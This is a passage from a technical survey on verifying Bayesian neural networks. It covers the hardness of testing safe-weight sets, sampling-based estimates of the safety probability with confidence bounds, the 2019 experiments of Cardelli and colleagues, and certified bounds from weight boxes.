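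Now let the specification limit the output to at most $(m - \tfrac{1}{2})/3$. The weight vector is unsafe if the puzzle has a solution, because the output then reaches $m/3$, and safe otherwise, because the output never exceeds $(m-1)/3$. Deciding whether $w \in H$ therefore determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

"Safe" corresponds here to "no solution", so the membership test belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and it is coNP-complete. Batten and colleagues call it NP-complete, but that label applies to finding a violation. The distinction does not affect running time, because an algorithm for one question answers the other, but it does matter for proofs. A single violating input proves that a network is unsafe, whereas no proof system can give every safe network a short proof of safety unless NP and coNP are equal.

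The test is hard because there can be so many activation patterns. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit. Twenty units have about a million patterns, so a computer could solve one linear program for each. A layer of 512 units, the size that Berrada and colleagues used for handwritten digits, has about $10^{154}$ patterns. Units that stay active or stay inactive throughout $T$ do not add to the count, so a large network can still be easy to test on a small enough input set.

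### Testing a whole box of weights

A certified bound has to cover a continuous range of weight vectors, usually a set of weight boxes. The test must show that every network in a box is safe, so both the input and the weights are variables.

For fixed weights, a mixed-integer linear program describes each hidden unit with a few linear inequalities and one zero-one variable indicating whether the unit is active. This encoding does not carry over directly to unknown weights, because each term $w_j z_j$ in the sum entering a unit is then a product of two unknowns.

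For fully connected ReLU networks, however, an exact linear encoding does exist. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, study networks in which each connection has an interval of possible weights, and they eliminate the weight variables. The values $z_j$ leaving a ReLU layer are never negative, so if $w_j$ ranges over $[l_j, u_j]$, the product $w_j z_j$ ranges over exactly $[l_j z_j, u_j z_j]$. With a bias in $[l_b, u_b]$, the unit's output $z'$ then has to satisfy

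$$\begin{aligned}
\textstyle\sum_j l_j z_j + l_b &\le z', & 0 &\le z', \\
z' &\le \textstyle\sum_j u_j z_j + u_b + M a, & z' &\le M(1 - a),
\end{aligned}$$

where $M$ is a large constant and the zero-one variable $a$ equals 1 when the unit outputs zero. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal prove that these conditions are exact: each solution corresponds to some choice of weights in the box, and each choice of weights gives a solution. Inputs to the first layer may be negative, but one more zero-one variable per input can record the sign.

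To illustrate the method, let $f_w(x) = w_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$ with $w_1 \in [0.5, 1]$, $w_2 \in [0.5, 1.2]$ and $x \in [0, 1]$, and require the output to be at most 1. The hidden value $h$ satisfies $0.5x \le h \le x$ and the output $y$ satisfies $0.5h \le y \le 1.2h$, so the calculation involves no product of unknowns. The largest possible $y$ is 1.2, so the weight box contains unsafe weights. Lowering the upper bound on $w_2$ to 1 makes the whole box safe.

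The box test is also in coNP when each weight belongs to a single connection, because an active-or-inactive pattern and a linear program can again show that a violation exists. It is coNP-complete because testing a single weight vector is the special case of a box with zero width. For a fully connected ReLU network, testing a box is therefore no harder, in this worst-case sense, than testing a single weight vector.

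Such programs can still be too slow to solve. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal ran the commercial solver Gurobi on a collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 units, and it did not finish, even though the network's weights were fixed. They obtained answers by merging units into a smaller network with interval weights, which gives a valid but wider output range. With the coarsest merging, the upper limit on the output varied by a factor of two depending on which units they merged.

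The elimination also depends on each weight appearing only once. In a convolutional layer, the same weight multiplies many different values. Suppose a weight in $[0, 1]$ multiplies the value 1 in two places and the network outputs the difference between the two products. The true output is always 0, but an encoding with a separate interval for each place would allow any output from $-1$ to 1. Rules that compare two copies of one network, such as monotonicity, also use each weight more than once.

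Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that sharing moves the problem into a different complexity class. The class $\exists\mathbb{R}$ contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It includes NP and is probably larger. The class $\forall\mathbb{R}$ contains the complementary problems, in which the question is whether no solution exists. Wurm shows that deciding whether every network in a weight box satisfies a specification is $\forall\mathbb{R}$-complete for ReLU networks, even under these restrictions:

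- each weight ranges over its own interval, independently of the others;
- no weight appears on more than two connections;
- every interval has a half-width of at most $P^{-c}$, where $P$ is the number of weights and $c$ is any constant chosen in advance;
- the permitted outputs form a single open half-space, such as $y > 0$.

The reduction starts from a known hard problem about real variables $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_k$, each confined to a short interval inside $[\tfrac{1}{2}, 2]$. The problem is to decide whether the variables can satisfy a set of constraints, each of the form $\xi_a + \xi_b = \xi_c$ or $\xi_a \xi_b = 1$. Wurm builds a network whose only input always equals 1. For each variable $\xi_i$, one weight leads from the input to a node $v_i$, so the node's value equals that weight and represents $\xi_i$. Sum constraints require no extra construction, because $v_a + v_b - v_c = 0$ is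 already linear.

For a constraint $\xi_a \xi_b = 1$, Wurm adds a new weight $q$ and uses it on two connections. One multiplies $v_a$ by $q$, and the other multiplies the input by $q$ so that a node has the value $q$. Requiring $q = v_b$ and $q v_a = 1$ then gives $\xi_a \xi_b = 1$. The network adds up the absolute values of all the quantities that should be zero, using $|t| = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. This total is positive for every choice of weights exactly when the original system has no solution, so the specification to test is that the output is always positive.

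The input is fixed, so the weights alone make this problem hard. The problem remains hard as the box shrinks, because the theorem covers intervals that get narrower as the network grows. A companion result shows that even in a network without activation functions, deciding whether some choice of weights makes the outputs satisfy a list of linear equations is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete, whereas the same question for fixed weights is a linear program.

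The theorem does not cover networks in which each weight appears on only one connection, a case Wurm leaves open. This case includes ordinary fully connected Bayesian networks with a weight box. For ReLU networks, the encoding by Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal places it in coNP, so it cannot be $\forall\mathbb{R}$-complete unless NP and $\exists\mathbb{R}$ are equal. Wurm's warning that no mixed-integer linear encoding of reasonable size can handle uncertain weights therefore applies to networks that share weights.

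The reduction also depends on the half-space being open. Specifications for Bayesian networks usually accept ties, so they would require an output of at least some fixed $\kappa > 0$ rather than an output above zero. When Wurm's system has no solution, the smallest output is positive but may be extremely close to zero, so the reduction does not provide a suitable $\kappa$. Both 2026 papers are preprints developed with substantial use of language models, according to their disclosures. Wurm states that he checked every proof, and the constructions here are simple enough for a reader to verify.

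### Adding up the safe probability

Even when a weight vector can be tested with very little computation, the integral can be easy or hard, depending on the weight distribution and the number of constraints. The simplest example is one linear neuron, $f_w(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j$, with a single input $x$ and the rule that the output must not exceed $t$. The safe-weight set is a half-space, and testing membership takes one sum.

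If the weights are independent Gaussians with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $s_j$, the output is a sum of Gaussians and hence Gaussian itself. Its mean is $\sum_j \mu_j x_j$ and its variance is $\sum_j s_j^2 x_j^2$, so

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - \sum_j \mu_j x_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2 x_j^2}}\right).$$

With 100 inputs equal to 1, weight means of 0.01, weight standard deviations of 0.05 and a limit of 2, the output has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The probability of safety is $\Phi(2) \approx 0.977$. The integral has 100 dimensions, but it reduces to one value of $\Phi$, which a computer can calculate to any desired number of digits in polynomial time.

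Now keep the same half-space and make each weight uniform on $[0, 1]$. The probability of safety becomes the volume of a cube cut by a plane. Write $a_j$ for the inputs and assume that they are positive integers. Without the upper limits $w_j \le 1$, the region would be a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, with volume $t^n / (n! \prod_j a_j)$. Inclusion–exclusion removes the parts in which some weights exceed 1 and gives

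$$V(t) = \frac{1}{n! \prod_j a_j} \sum_{J \subseteq \{1, \dots, n\}} (-1)^{|J|} \max\big(0,\; t - a(J)\big)^n, \qquad a(J) = \sum_{j \in J} a_j.$$

For $a = (1, 2, 3)$ and $t = 3$, the nonzero terms sum to $27 - 8 - 1 = 18$ and the divisor is 36, so the volume is 0.5. The symmetry of the cube gives the same value, since it makes the output symmetric about its mean of 3.

The sum runs over $2^n$ subsets, but this does not prove that the volume is hard to compute, because a shorter formula might exist. The evidence against a shorter formula comes from counting problems. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because a nonzero count means that one does. One #P-hard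 problem is counting the subsets of a list of integers that add up to a given total $k$.

An algorithm for exact volumes would solve this counting problem. Between consecutive integers, $V(t)$ is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$. As $t$ passes $k$, the subsets with $a(J) = k$ begin to contribute, and the polynomial changes by $c_k (t-k)^n / (n! \prod_j a_j)$, where $c_k$ is the number of these subsets with even size minus the number with odd size. We could use the algorithm to compute $V$ at $n + 1$ points between $k - 1$ and $k$, fit the polynomial through them, and subtract its value at $k + 1$ from $V(k+1)$. The difference is $c_k / (n! \prod_j a_j)$, which gives $c_k$.

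Subsets of even and odd size can cancel. In the example with $a = (1, 2, 3)$, both $\{3\}$ and $\{1, 2\}$ add up to 3, and $c_3 = 0$. Adding the same large number $L$ to every $a_j$ prevents this. A subset of size $r$ that used to add up to $k$ now adds up to $k + rL$, so subsets with the same new total all have the same size and therefore the same sign. Repeating the calculation for every $r$ and adding the counts gives the number of subsets that originally added up to $k$. Computing the volume exactly is therefore #P-hard, a result usually credited to a 1988 paper by Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze.

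The proof relies on inputs with many digits. If the inputs are pixel values from 0 to 255, the subsets of a 784-pixel image have at most 199,921 different totals. A computer can work through the pixels one at a time, keeping the signed count for each total, and then evaluate the formula with one term per total. So for ordinary images, the exact answer is quick to compute even in this standard hard case.

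Gaussian weights remain easy for somewhat larger problems than one neuron with one limit. Take a linear classifier with ten classes and independent Gaussian weights, and require class $c$ to have the highest score at a single input. The ten scores are independent Gaussians with means $m_j$ and standard deviations $\tau_j$. Fixing the score of class $c$ makes the nine comparisons independent of each other, which leaves

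$$P_{\text{safe}} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{\tau_c}\, \varphi\!\left(\frac{y - m_c}{\tau_c}\right) \prod_{j \ne c} \Phi\!\left(\frac{y - m_j}{\tau_j}\right) dy.$$

For images of 784 pixels this replaces an integral over 7,840 weights by an integral over one variable.

For a single linear neuron, the probability can also be computed over a box of inputs. If each input may move by up to $\epsilon$ from $x^*$, the largest output is $\sum_j (w_j x^*_j + \epsilon |w_j|)$. The terms are independent but no longer Gaussian, so the formula with $\Phi$ does not apply. An analyst can still compute the distribution of the sum numerically, adding one term at a time.

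With many constraints, Gaussian weights become hard as well. Consider a network with one input fixed at 1, no hidden layer, no biases and $n$ outputs, so that output $j$ is simply $w_j$. Let $S$ require $0 \le y_j \le 1$ for every $j$, and also $\sum_j a_j y_j \le t$. These $2n + 1$ linear constraints make $H$ the cut cube from above. If every weight has mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, then

$$(2\pi s^2)^{-n/2}\, e^{-n/(2s^2)}\, V(t) \;\le\; P_{\text{safe}} \;\le\; (2\pi s^2)^{-n/2}\, V(t).$$

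For very large $s$ the two sides almost coincide, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ determines $V(t)$ to many digits. The volume is a fraction with a known denominator, so enough digits identify it exactly. Computing $P_{\text{safe}}$ to that precision is therefore #P-hard for Gaussian weights too, even though the network has no hidden layer and checking whether a given weight vector is safe is trivial.

Hidden layers remove the structure that makes the simpler cases tractable. With one hidden layer, one input, one output and independent weights, the output is still a sum of independent terms, one per hidden unit, so numerical addition works. A second hidden layer breaks this independence because all its units receive the same random values from the first, so the analyst has to integrate over the joint values of a whole layer. When $T$ is a box, the worst input also changes with the weights, and the boundary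 of $H$ consists of curved polynomial pieces instead of planes. Wurm expects the counting versions of the basic ReLU verification problems to be #P-complete, but lists them as unstudied.

Numerical integration on a grid is impractical because using ten values for each of $n$ weights requires $10^n$ membership tests. With only 20 weights, these tests would take about three million years at a million per second.

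Even a completed grid of this kind would be too coarse. For example, with 100 weights uniform on $[0, 1]$, inputs equal to 1 and a limit of 50, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is exactly one half. Ten intervals per weight divide the cube into $10^{100}$ cells. The sum of the weights varies by 10 within each cell, while its standard deviation over the whole cube is only about 2.9. The boundary between safe and unsafe weights therefore cuts through about 92% of the cells, and testing the centre of such a cell does not show whether the rest of the cell is safe. Halving the width of the cells would multiply their number by $2^{100}$.

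### The posterior as a further difficulty

The calculations above assume that $q$ has a known formula. The exact Bayesian answer is a ratio of two integrals,

$$P^{\text{post}}_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\int_H p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw}{\int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw},$$

and the denominator $p(D)$ is the one that makes Bayesian training intractable. It has nothing to do with the specification, so it remains a problem even when $H$ is as simple as a half-space.

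Either integral can be hard while the other is easy. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior is exactly Gaussian, and the probability of meeting a single limit on the output at a single input is again one value of $\Phi$. For the network with $2n + 1$ constraints, the integral over $H$ is #P-hard even though the weights have a known Gaussian distribution. In a linear classifier with a softmax likelihood, the membership test for one input takes a few sums, but the posterior has no closed form.

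The two integrals have the same form if the labels contain no noise. The likelihood is then 1 for weights that classify every training input correctly and 0 for all others. The weights with likelihood 1 form a set $H_D$, which is the safe-weight set for a list of specifications, one per training input. The ratio becomes

$$P^{\text{post}}_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\Pr_{w \sim p}(w \in H \cap H_D)}{\Pr_{w \sim p}(w \in H_D)},$$

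where $p$ is the prior. Normalising the posterior is then itself a probability-of-safety problem, with the prior as the weight distribution.

Variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo both avoid computing the denominator in Bayes' rule. Variational inference produces a fitted Gaussian, so the analyst must still test whether weights belong to the safe-weight set $H$ and integrate the Gaussian over $H$. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a list of sampled networks, so the analyst only has to test whether each network's weights belong to $H$.

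### When an estimate is enough

Most users of $P_{\text{safe}}$ need only an approximate value. For the cut cube, this is easy to get by drawing weight vectors and reporting the fraction that satisfy $\sum_j a_j w_j \le t$. The number of draws needed for a given error does not depend on the number of weights. The same procedure works for any network on which a verifier can finish the membership test, so #P-hardness does not prevent estimating $P_{\text{safe}}$ to within, say, 0.01.

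When the membership test is intractable, however, even a rough estimate can be hard to compute. This follows from the noise analysis in Soltanalian's paper, which uses puzzles that either have a solution or have at least 10% of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. If the output limit is $19m/60$, the network for a solvable puzzle exceeds it by at least $m/60$ at some input, while the network for the other kind stays at least $m/60$ below it at every input.

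Soltanalian then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, rounds the results to a fine grid and clips them to $[-2, 2]$. An upper bound on the resulting change in the output averages less than $0.009m$, and its random fluctuations around that average grow only like $\sqrt{m}$. The margin is about $0.0167m$, so the noisy network gets the same verdict as the original with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$. Every puzzle in the construction has at least 64 clauses, so this probability is above 0.9996.

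The distribution of the noisy weights can serve as $q$. The original weights lie in $[-1, 1]$, so clipping affects a weight only if the noise moves it by at least 2,048 standard deviations, and $q$ is effectively a finely rounded independent Gaussian. Under this $q$, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is below 0.0004 if the puzzle has a solution and above 0.9996 if it is of the other kind. An algorithm that could estimate $P_{\text{safe}}$ to within 0.49 for every network could therefore distinguish the two kinds of puzzle, so even this rough estimate is NP-hard in the worst case.

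Soltanalian concludes that no exact verifier can have polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Under the same assumption, there is no general guarantee that hard networks depend on weights so finely tuned that random draws would almost always miss them. This is relevant to Bayesian neural networks because each sampled network is a noisy copy of the mean network.

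The starting networks in these proofs are translated from logic puzzles rather than trained. Soltanalian points out that the theorem does not predict how long a verifier takes on trained networks, and that it does not rule out fast algorithms when the input has few dimensions, when few units can switch on or off, or when training has produced large margins. Batten and colleagues infer from NP-completeness that computing the exact $P_{\text{safe}}$ is infeasible "even for moderately sized networks". They may well be right, but worst-case theorems describe how the effort grows and do not establish the size at which a calculation becomes infeasible. For a particular trained network, the measured running time of a verifier is better evidence of feasibility.

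## Estimating the probability by sampling weights

An analyst who cannot calculate $P_{\text{safe}}$ can estimate it by repeating a simple experiment: draw a weight vector from $q$, build the ordinary network with those weights, and test whether it satisfies $(T, S)$. If $k$ of $n$ independent draws give safe networks, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{k}{n} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}_H\big(w^{(i)}\big).$$

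The expected value of the sampling estimate is exactly $P_{\text{safe}}$ if the test for membership in the safe-weight set is always correct. Sampling avoids computing the integral over weight space, but each draw still requires this test, which can be hard.

### How many draws are needed

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the estimate is likely to stray. Write $p$ for $P_{\text{safe}}$ and $Z_i$ for $\mathbf{1}_H(w^{(i)})$. For any $s > 0$, applying Markov's inequality to the exponential of the summed errors gives

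$$\Pr(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(Z_i - p)}\big] \;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon + ns^2/8}.$$

The product comes from the independence of the draws. The second step holds because a variable with mean zero, whose values span an interval of length 1, has an average exponential of at most $e^{s^2/8}$. Choosing $s = 4\varepsilon$ makes the bound as small as possible, namely $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Errors in the other direction obey the same limit, so the total probability of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This is no greater than $\delta$ when

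$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence, $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ and the formula requires 26,492 draws.

The number of weights does not appear in the formula because each sampled network contributes only one yes-or-no result. A network with four weights therefore needs as many draws as one with four million, although each test usually takes longer on the larger network.

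Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, $p = 1/2$, so it requires more draws than necessary when $p$ is close to 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. Its one-sided lower limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more safe draws would have probability $\delta$. If 500 out of 500 draws are safe, the 95% lower limit solves $p^{500} = 0.05$, which gives $p \approx 0.994$, compared with 0.945 from Hoeffding's inequality. One failure would reduce the Clopper–Pearson limit to about 0.991.

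*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence requires 18,445 draws with Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. Budde and colleagues also warn against the textbook interval based on the normal approximation, because it can miss the true value more often than its stated confidence allows. If all 500 of 500 draws are safe, for example, that interval contains only $P_{\text{safe}} = 1$, a value that is almost never possible with Gaussian weights.

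All these formulas assume independent draws. Independent draws are easy to take from a fitted Gaussian, but successive states of a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain are correlated. An analyst can get independent draws by picking at random, with replacement, from a stored list of networks, but the estimate then describes only the networks on that list.

### The framework of Cardelli and colleagues

Cardelli and colleagues brought this procedure to Bayesian neural networks in 2019. They took it from statistical model checking, which simulates a random system many times to estimate the probability that it has some property. Both of their measures are failure probabilities. The first, $p_1$, is the probability that the softmax output changes by more than $\Delta$ somewhere in $T$, and the second, $p_2$, is the probability that the randomly drawn class changes. Estimating $p_2$ therefore requires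 drawing a class for the central input $x^*$ along with each weight vector.

They accepted an error of $\varepsilon = 0.075$ with probability at most $\delta = 0.075$, for which Hoeffding's formula requires 292 draws. To save verification time, they used a sharper bound by Pascal Massart that needs fewer draws when the probability is near 0 or 1. Massart's bound depends on the unknown probability itself. Following Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2018), in *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking*, they therefore recompute a confidence interval $[a, b]$ after every draw and insert its least favourable end. The interval may miss the true value with probability $\alpha$, which comes out of the total allowance $\delta$. Sampling stops at 292 draws, or earlier if

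$$n > \frac{2}{9\varepsilon^2} \ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\delta - \alpha}\right) \times
\begin{cases}
(3b + \varepsilon)\big(3(1-b) - \varepsilon\big) & \text{if } b < 1/2, \\
\big(3(1-a) + \varepsilon\big)(3a + \varepsilon) & \text{if } a > 1/2.
\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, Cardelli and colleagues need at most 181 draws once $a$ reaches 0.9, and at most 171 once $b$ falls to 0.1. If every draw gives the same result and the interval is Clopper–Pearson, sampling stops after fewer than 100 draws.

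The early stopping weakens the guarantee. The theorem of Jegourel and colleagues limits the error for a sample size fixed in advance, but the algorithm's sample size depends on the data. Budde and colleagues show that rechecking an interval after every draw can push the error rate above its stated level, because the estimate and the width of the interval are correlated. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) finds a related gap in the proof of another sequential rule, by Chen. Massart's bound is conservative, so the actual error rate in the 2019 experiments may still be below 7.5%, but the theorem does not prove it. A two-step procedure avoids the problem by using one batch of draws to find a rough interval, calculating the sample size from it, and then testing that many fresh networks.

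### What the 2019 experiments found

Cardelli and colleagues compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. They trained a fully connected network with 512 hidden units, first on handwritten ones and sevens and then on all ten digits. They also trained a convolutional network with about 4.3 million weights on two classes of traffic sign.

For the ones and sevens, a verifier calculated the range of each sampled network's output over $T$. The verifier did not scale to whole images, so only the pixels in one marked feature could vary. As $T$ grew or $\Delta$ shrank, the estimated robustness fell smoothly under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference. Under dropout it dropped sharply from 1 to 0, as would happen if all the sampled networks were nearly the same. The three methods had similar accuracy, so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown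 this difference. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout may underestimate the uncertainty in the weights.

For the full digit set and the traffic signs, they attacked each sampled network with gradient methods instead of verifying it. On 50 test digits, weak attacks consistently failed against the dropout networks, but the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo networks were more robust to strong attacks. On the traffic signs, strong attacks reduced the robustness of the variational networks to zero, but the networks from the other two methods kept some robustness. Part of this remaining robustness comes from the definition of $p_2$, because a network whose output has changed can still draw the original class by chance. The variational networks were too confident for this to happen often. A higher score can therefore reflect a network's uncertainty rather than its resistance to attack.

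The error allowance also limits these comparisons, because two estimates that are each accurate to within 0.075 can differ by 0.15 when the true probabilities are equal. The 7.5% chance of a larger error applies to each image separately, so the expected number of larger errors among 50 estimates is at most 3.75. By the union bound, replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/50$ ensures that all 50 estimates are within 0.075 with 92.5% confidence, but it raises the Hoeffding sample size from 292 to 640.

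### Later uses

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, apply the same sampling guarantee to Bayesian networks that steer a simulated car. For each camera image, they estimate the probability that a sampled network's steering angle lies within a tolerance of the chosen angle. This is $P_{\text{safe}}$ for an input set containing one image, so each membership test takes one run of the network and is fast enough to use while driving. They choose Hoeffding's fixed sample size over a sequential rule because knowing the number of draws in advance lets them run the draws in parallel. To estimate the probability that the car stays safe for a given time, they sample simulated drives instead of weights.

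*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* uses both of Cardelli's measures to compare priors on a breast cancer dataset. It replaces the randomly drawn class in $p_2$ with the highest-scoring class, so whether a network passes depends only on its weights. An outcome counts as safe if none of the 100 attacked networks changes its label. With the Dirichlet Student's t prior, 76.1% of outcomes were safe, compared with 58.3% for a Gaussian prior. Every network changed its label in 2.9% of outcomes with the Dirichlet Student's t prior and 14.7% with the Gaussian.

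These figures are useful for comparing priors but do not guarantee safety. Even with a perfect membership test, 100 safe draws out of 100 would give a 95% lower confidence limit of only 0.970 on the probability. The single-step attack is far from a perfect test, and some of the difference between priors could come from how easily one gradient step finds a bad input.

### Bias from attacks and incomplete verifiers

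A failed attack does not prove that a network is safe, so counting every network that survives the attack as safe overestimates $P_{\text{safe}}$. For example, suppose a gradient attack on the two-weight network with inputs in $[-1, 1]$ always starts at $x = 1$. When $w_1$ is negative, the hidden unit is inactive there and the gradient is zero, so the attack never reaches the bad input at $x = -1$. With more draws, the estimate converges to 0.948 and its confidence interval narrows around that value, although the true probability is 0.896.

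An incomplete verifier has the opposite bias. It leaves some safe networks unproved, so counting only the proved ones underestimates $P_{\text{safe}}$.

Running both tests on each sampled network turns the two biases into a bracket:

$$\Pr_{w \sim q}(\text{verifier proves } w \text{ safe}) \;\le\; P_{\text{safe}} \;\le\; 1 - \Pr_{w \sim q}(\text{attack finds a violation}).$$

Suppose the verifier proves 9,000 of 10,000 sampled networks safe, the attack breaks 400, and 600 remain undecided. The lower estimate of $P_{\text{safe}}$ is then 0.90 and the upper estimate is 0.96. With an error probability of 0.005 for each, the sampling margin is $\sqrt{\ln(200)/20{,}000} \approx 0.016$. Subtracting it from the lower estimate and adding it to the upper one places $P_{\text{safe}}$ between 0.884 and 0.976 with 99% confidence.

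More draws shrink the margin of 0.016 but not the gap of 0.06, which only a stronger attack or verifier can close. Dropping the undecided networks would give a single estimate, $9{,}000/9{,}400 \approx 0.957$, but this assumes that they are safe as often as the decided ones. That is doubtful because networks close to the boundary of $H$ are often the hardest to decide. For a safety claim, an analyst should count undecided networks as unsafe.

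By this standard, the 2019 results for the full digit set and the traffic signs are upper estimates, because they rely on attacks. The results for ones and sevens rely on a verifier, but they cover a much smaller input set than the whole image.

### Confidence instead of certainty

The main objection to sampling is that its guarantee holds only with confidence $1 - \delta$. An unlucky set of draws can make an unsafe weight distribution look safe, with no sign of the error in the results. The algorithms of Batten and colleagues, by contrast, compute bounds that hold with certainty.

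A very small $\delta$ requires relatively few extra samples because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, reducing $\delta$ from 0.01 to one in a million raises the sample size from 26,492 to 72,544. At that level, an error is probably more likely to come from a faulty verifier or random-number generator than from an unlucky sample. The analyst can claim confidence $1 - \delta$ only if they follow the sampling plan and don't repeat the experiment until the result looks good.

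Sampling works with any weight distribution that the analyst can draw from and any verifier for fixed networks. It does not require searching for regions of safe weights. Cardelli and colleagues applied it to a network with millions of weights, although they used attacks to test each sampled network. For a network of that size, a statement with 99.9999% confidence is more useful than a bound that holds with certainty but is too loose to be informative. Sampling loses this advantage if testing whether weights belong to the safe-weight set is intractable.

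Increasing precision takes many more draws than increasing confidence, since halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number. Cardelli and colleagues needed about 120 seconds per image on average. If each image took between 94 and 292 draws, the range their stopping rule allows, 26,492 draws would take roughly three to nine hours per image on the same equipment.

### Very small failure probabilities

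Sampling becomes expensive when failures are rare because most draws reveal nothing about them. Let $r = 1 - P_{\text{safe}}$. An analyst expects to wait $1/r$ draws for the first failure. Without any failures, the number of safe draws needed to show that the failure probability is at most $r$ is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1 - r)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{r}.$$

If every sampled weight vector meets the specification, about $3/r$ draws are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of violating it is at most $r$. A limit of one in a thousand requires 2,995 draws, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million. At 0.4 seconds per test, three million tests would take about two weeks on a single machine.

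Estimating a small failure probability $r$ takes even more draws than bounding it, because the error has to be small relative to $r$. An absolute error of 0.01 is useless if $r$ is 0.001. Jegourel and colleagues give a version of Massart's bound for relative error and note that the required sample size grows rapidly as the probability approaches zero. For a relative error of 10% at 95% confidence, their formula requires about 762,000 draws when $r$ is 0.001 and 762 million when it is one in a million.

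In the one-weight network with a standard deviation of 0.01, the failure probability is about $3 \times 10^{-89}$. No feasible experiment would produce a single failure, so the lower limit on $P_{\text{safe}}$ would depend only on how many draws the analyst could run. A formula for $q$ makes the failure probability easy to calculate in this network, but sampling does not use the formula.

Rare-event methods try to use such knowledge by steering the draws towards failures and correcting for the change. Jegourel and colleagues note that these methods need either full knowledge of the distribution or an accurate score of how close each draw is to failing, and that their error bounds are only approximate. A fitted Gaussian is fully known, and the worst-case margin $m(w)$ would be a natural score. But calculating $m(w)$ exactly requires solving the verification problem for each network, and estimating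 it with an attack could steer the search away from failures that the attack misses.

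## Certified bounds from boxes of weights

A certified bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ comes from proving a whole set $A$ of weight vectors safe. Such a set lies inside the safe-weight set $H$, so

$$\Pr_{w \sim q}(w \in A) \;\le\; \Pr_{w \sim q}(w \in H) = P_{\text{safe}}.$$

The set $A$ does not have to resemble $H$. A poorly chosen $A$ gives a low bound, but the bound still holds with certainty.

Wicker and colleagues built $A$ from weight boxes in 2020. Boxes have two advantages: interval arithmetic can pass them through a network, and their probability under independent Gaussian weights has a simple formula. If $B_1, \dots, B_M$ are safe boxes that do not overlap, their probabilities add up:

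$$P_{\text{safe}} \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} \Pr_{w \sim q}(w \in B_i).$$

### The 2020 algorithm

The algorithm takes a specification $(T, S)$, a number of draws $N$ and a weight margin $\gamma$, which sets the size of the boxes.

1. Draw a weight vector $w'$ from $q$.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight range over $[w'_j - \gamma s_j,\; w'_j + \gamma s_j]$, where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of that weight.
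3. Pass the box and $T$ through the network together. This gives limits $y^L$ and $y^U$ on the output that hold for every input in $T$ and every weight vector in the box.
4. Keep the box if every output between those limits lies in $S$. Otherwise discard it.
5. After $N$ draws, deal with any overlaps between the boxes and add up their probability.

The printed algorithm multiplies $\gamma$ by the variance instead of the standard deviation, but the code excerpt that Batten and colleagues reprint uses the standard deviation. The difference is large for narrow distributions. If $s_j = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 2.5$, the printed rule gives a half-width of 0.0025 standard deviations, while the code gives 2.5. Either rule gives a valid bound, because step 4 checks whatever box it receives.

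The two-weight network $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x))$, with inputs in $[-1, 1]$ and outputs required to be at most 1, illustrates the effect of the margin $\gamma$. Suppose both weights are standard Gaussians and $\gamma = 0.5$. The draw $(0.3, 0.4)$ gives the box $[-0.2, 0.8] \times [-0.1, 0.9]$. The largest output in it is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, so the algorithm keeps the box, which has probability 0.131. The draw $(0.8, 0.9)$ is also safe, but its box includes $(1.3, 1.4)$, where the output can reach 1.82, so the algorithm discards it. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the second box would pass, but its probability would be only 0.003.

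The limits from step 3 can be too loose to prove a safe box safe, so the algorithm cannot count discarded boxes as unsafe.

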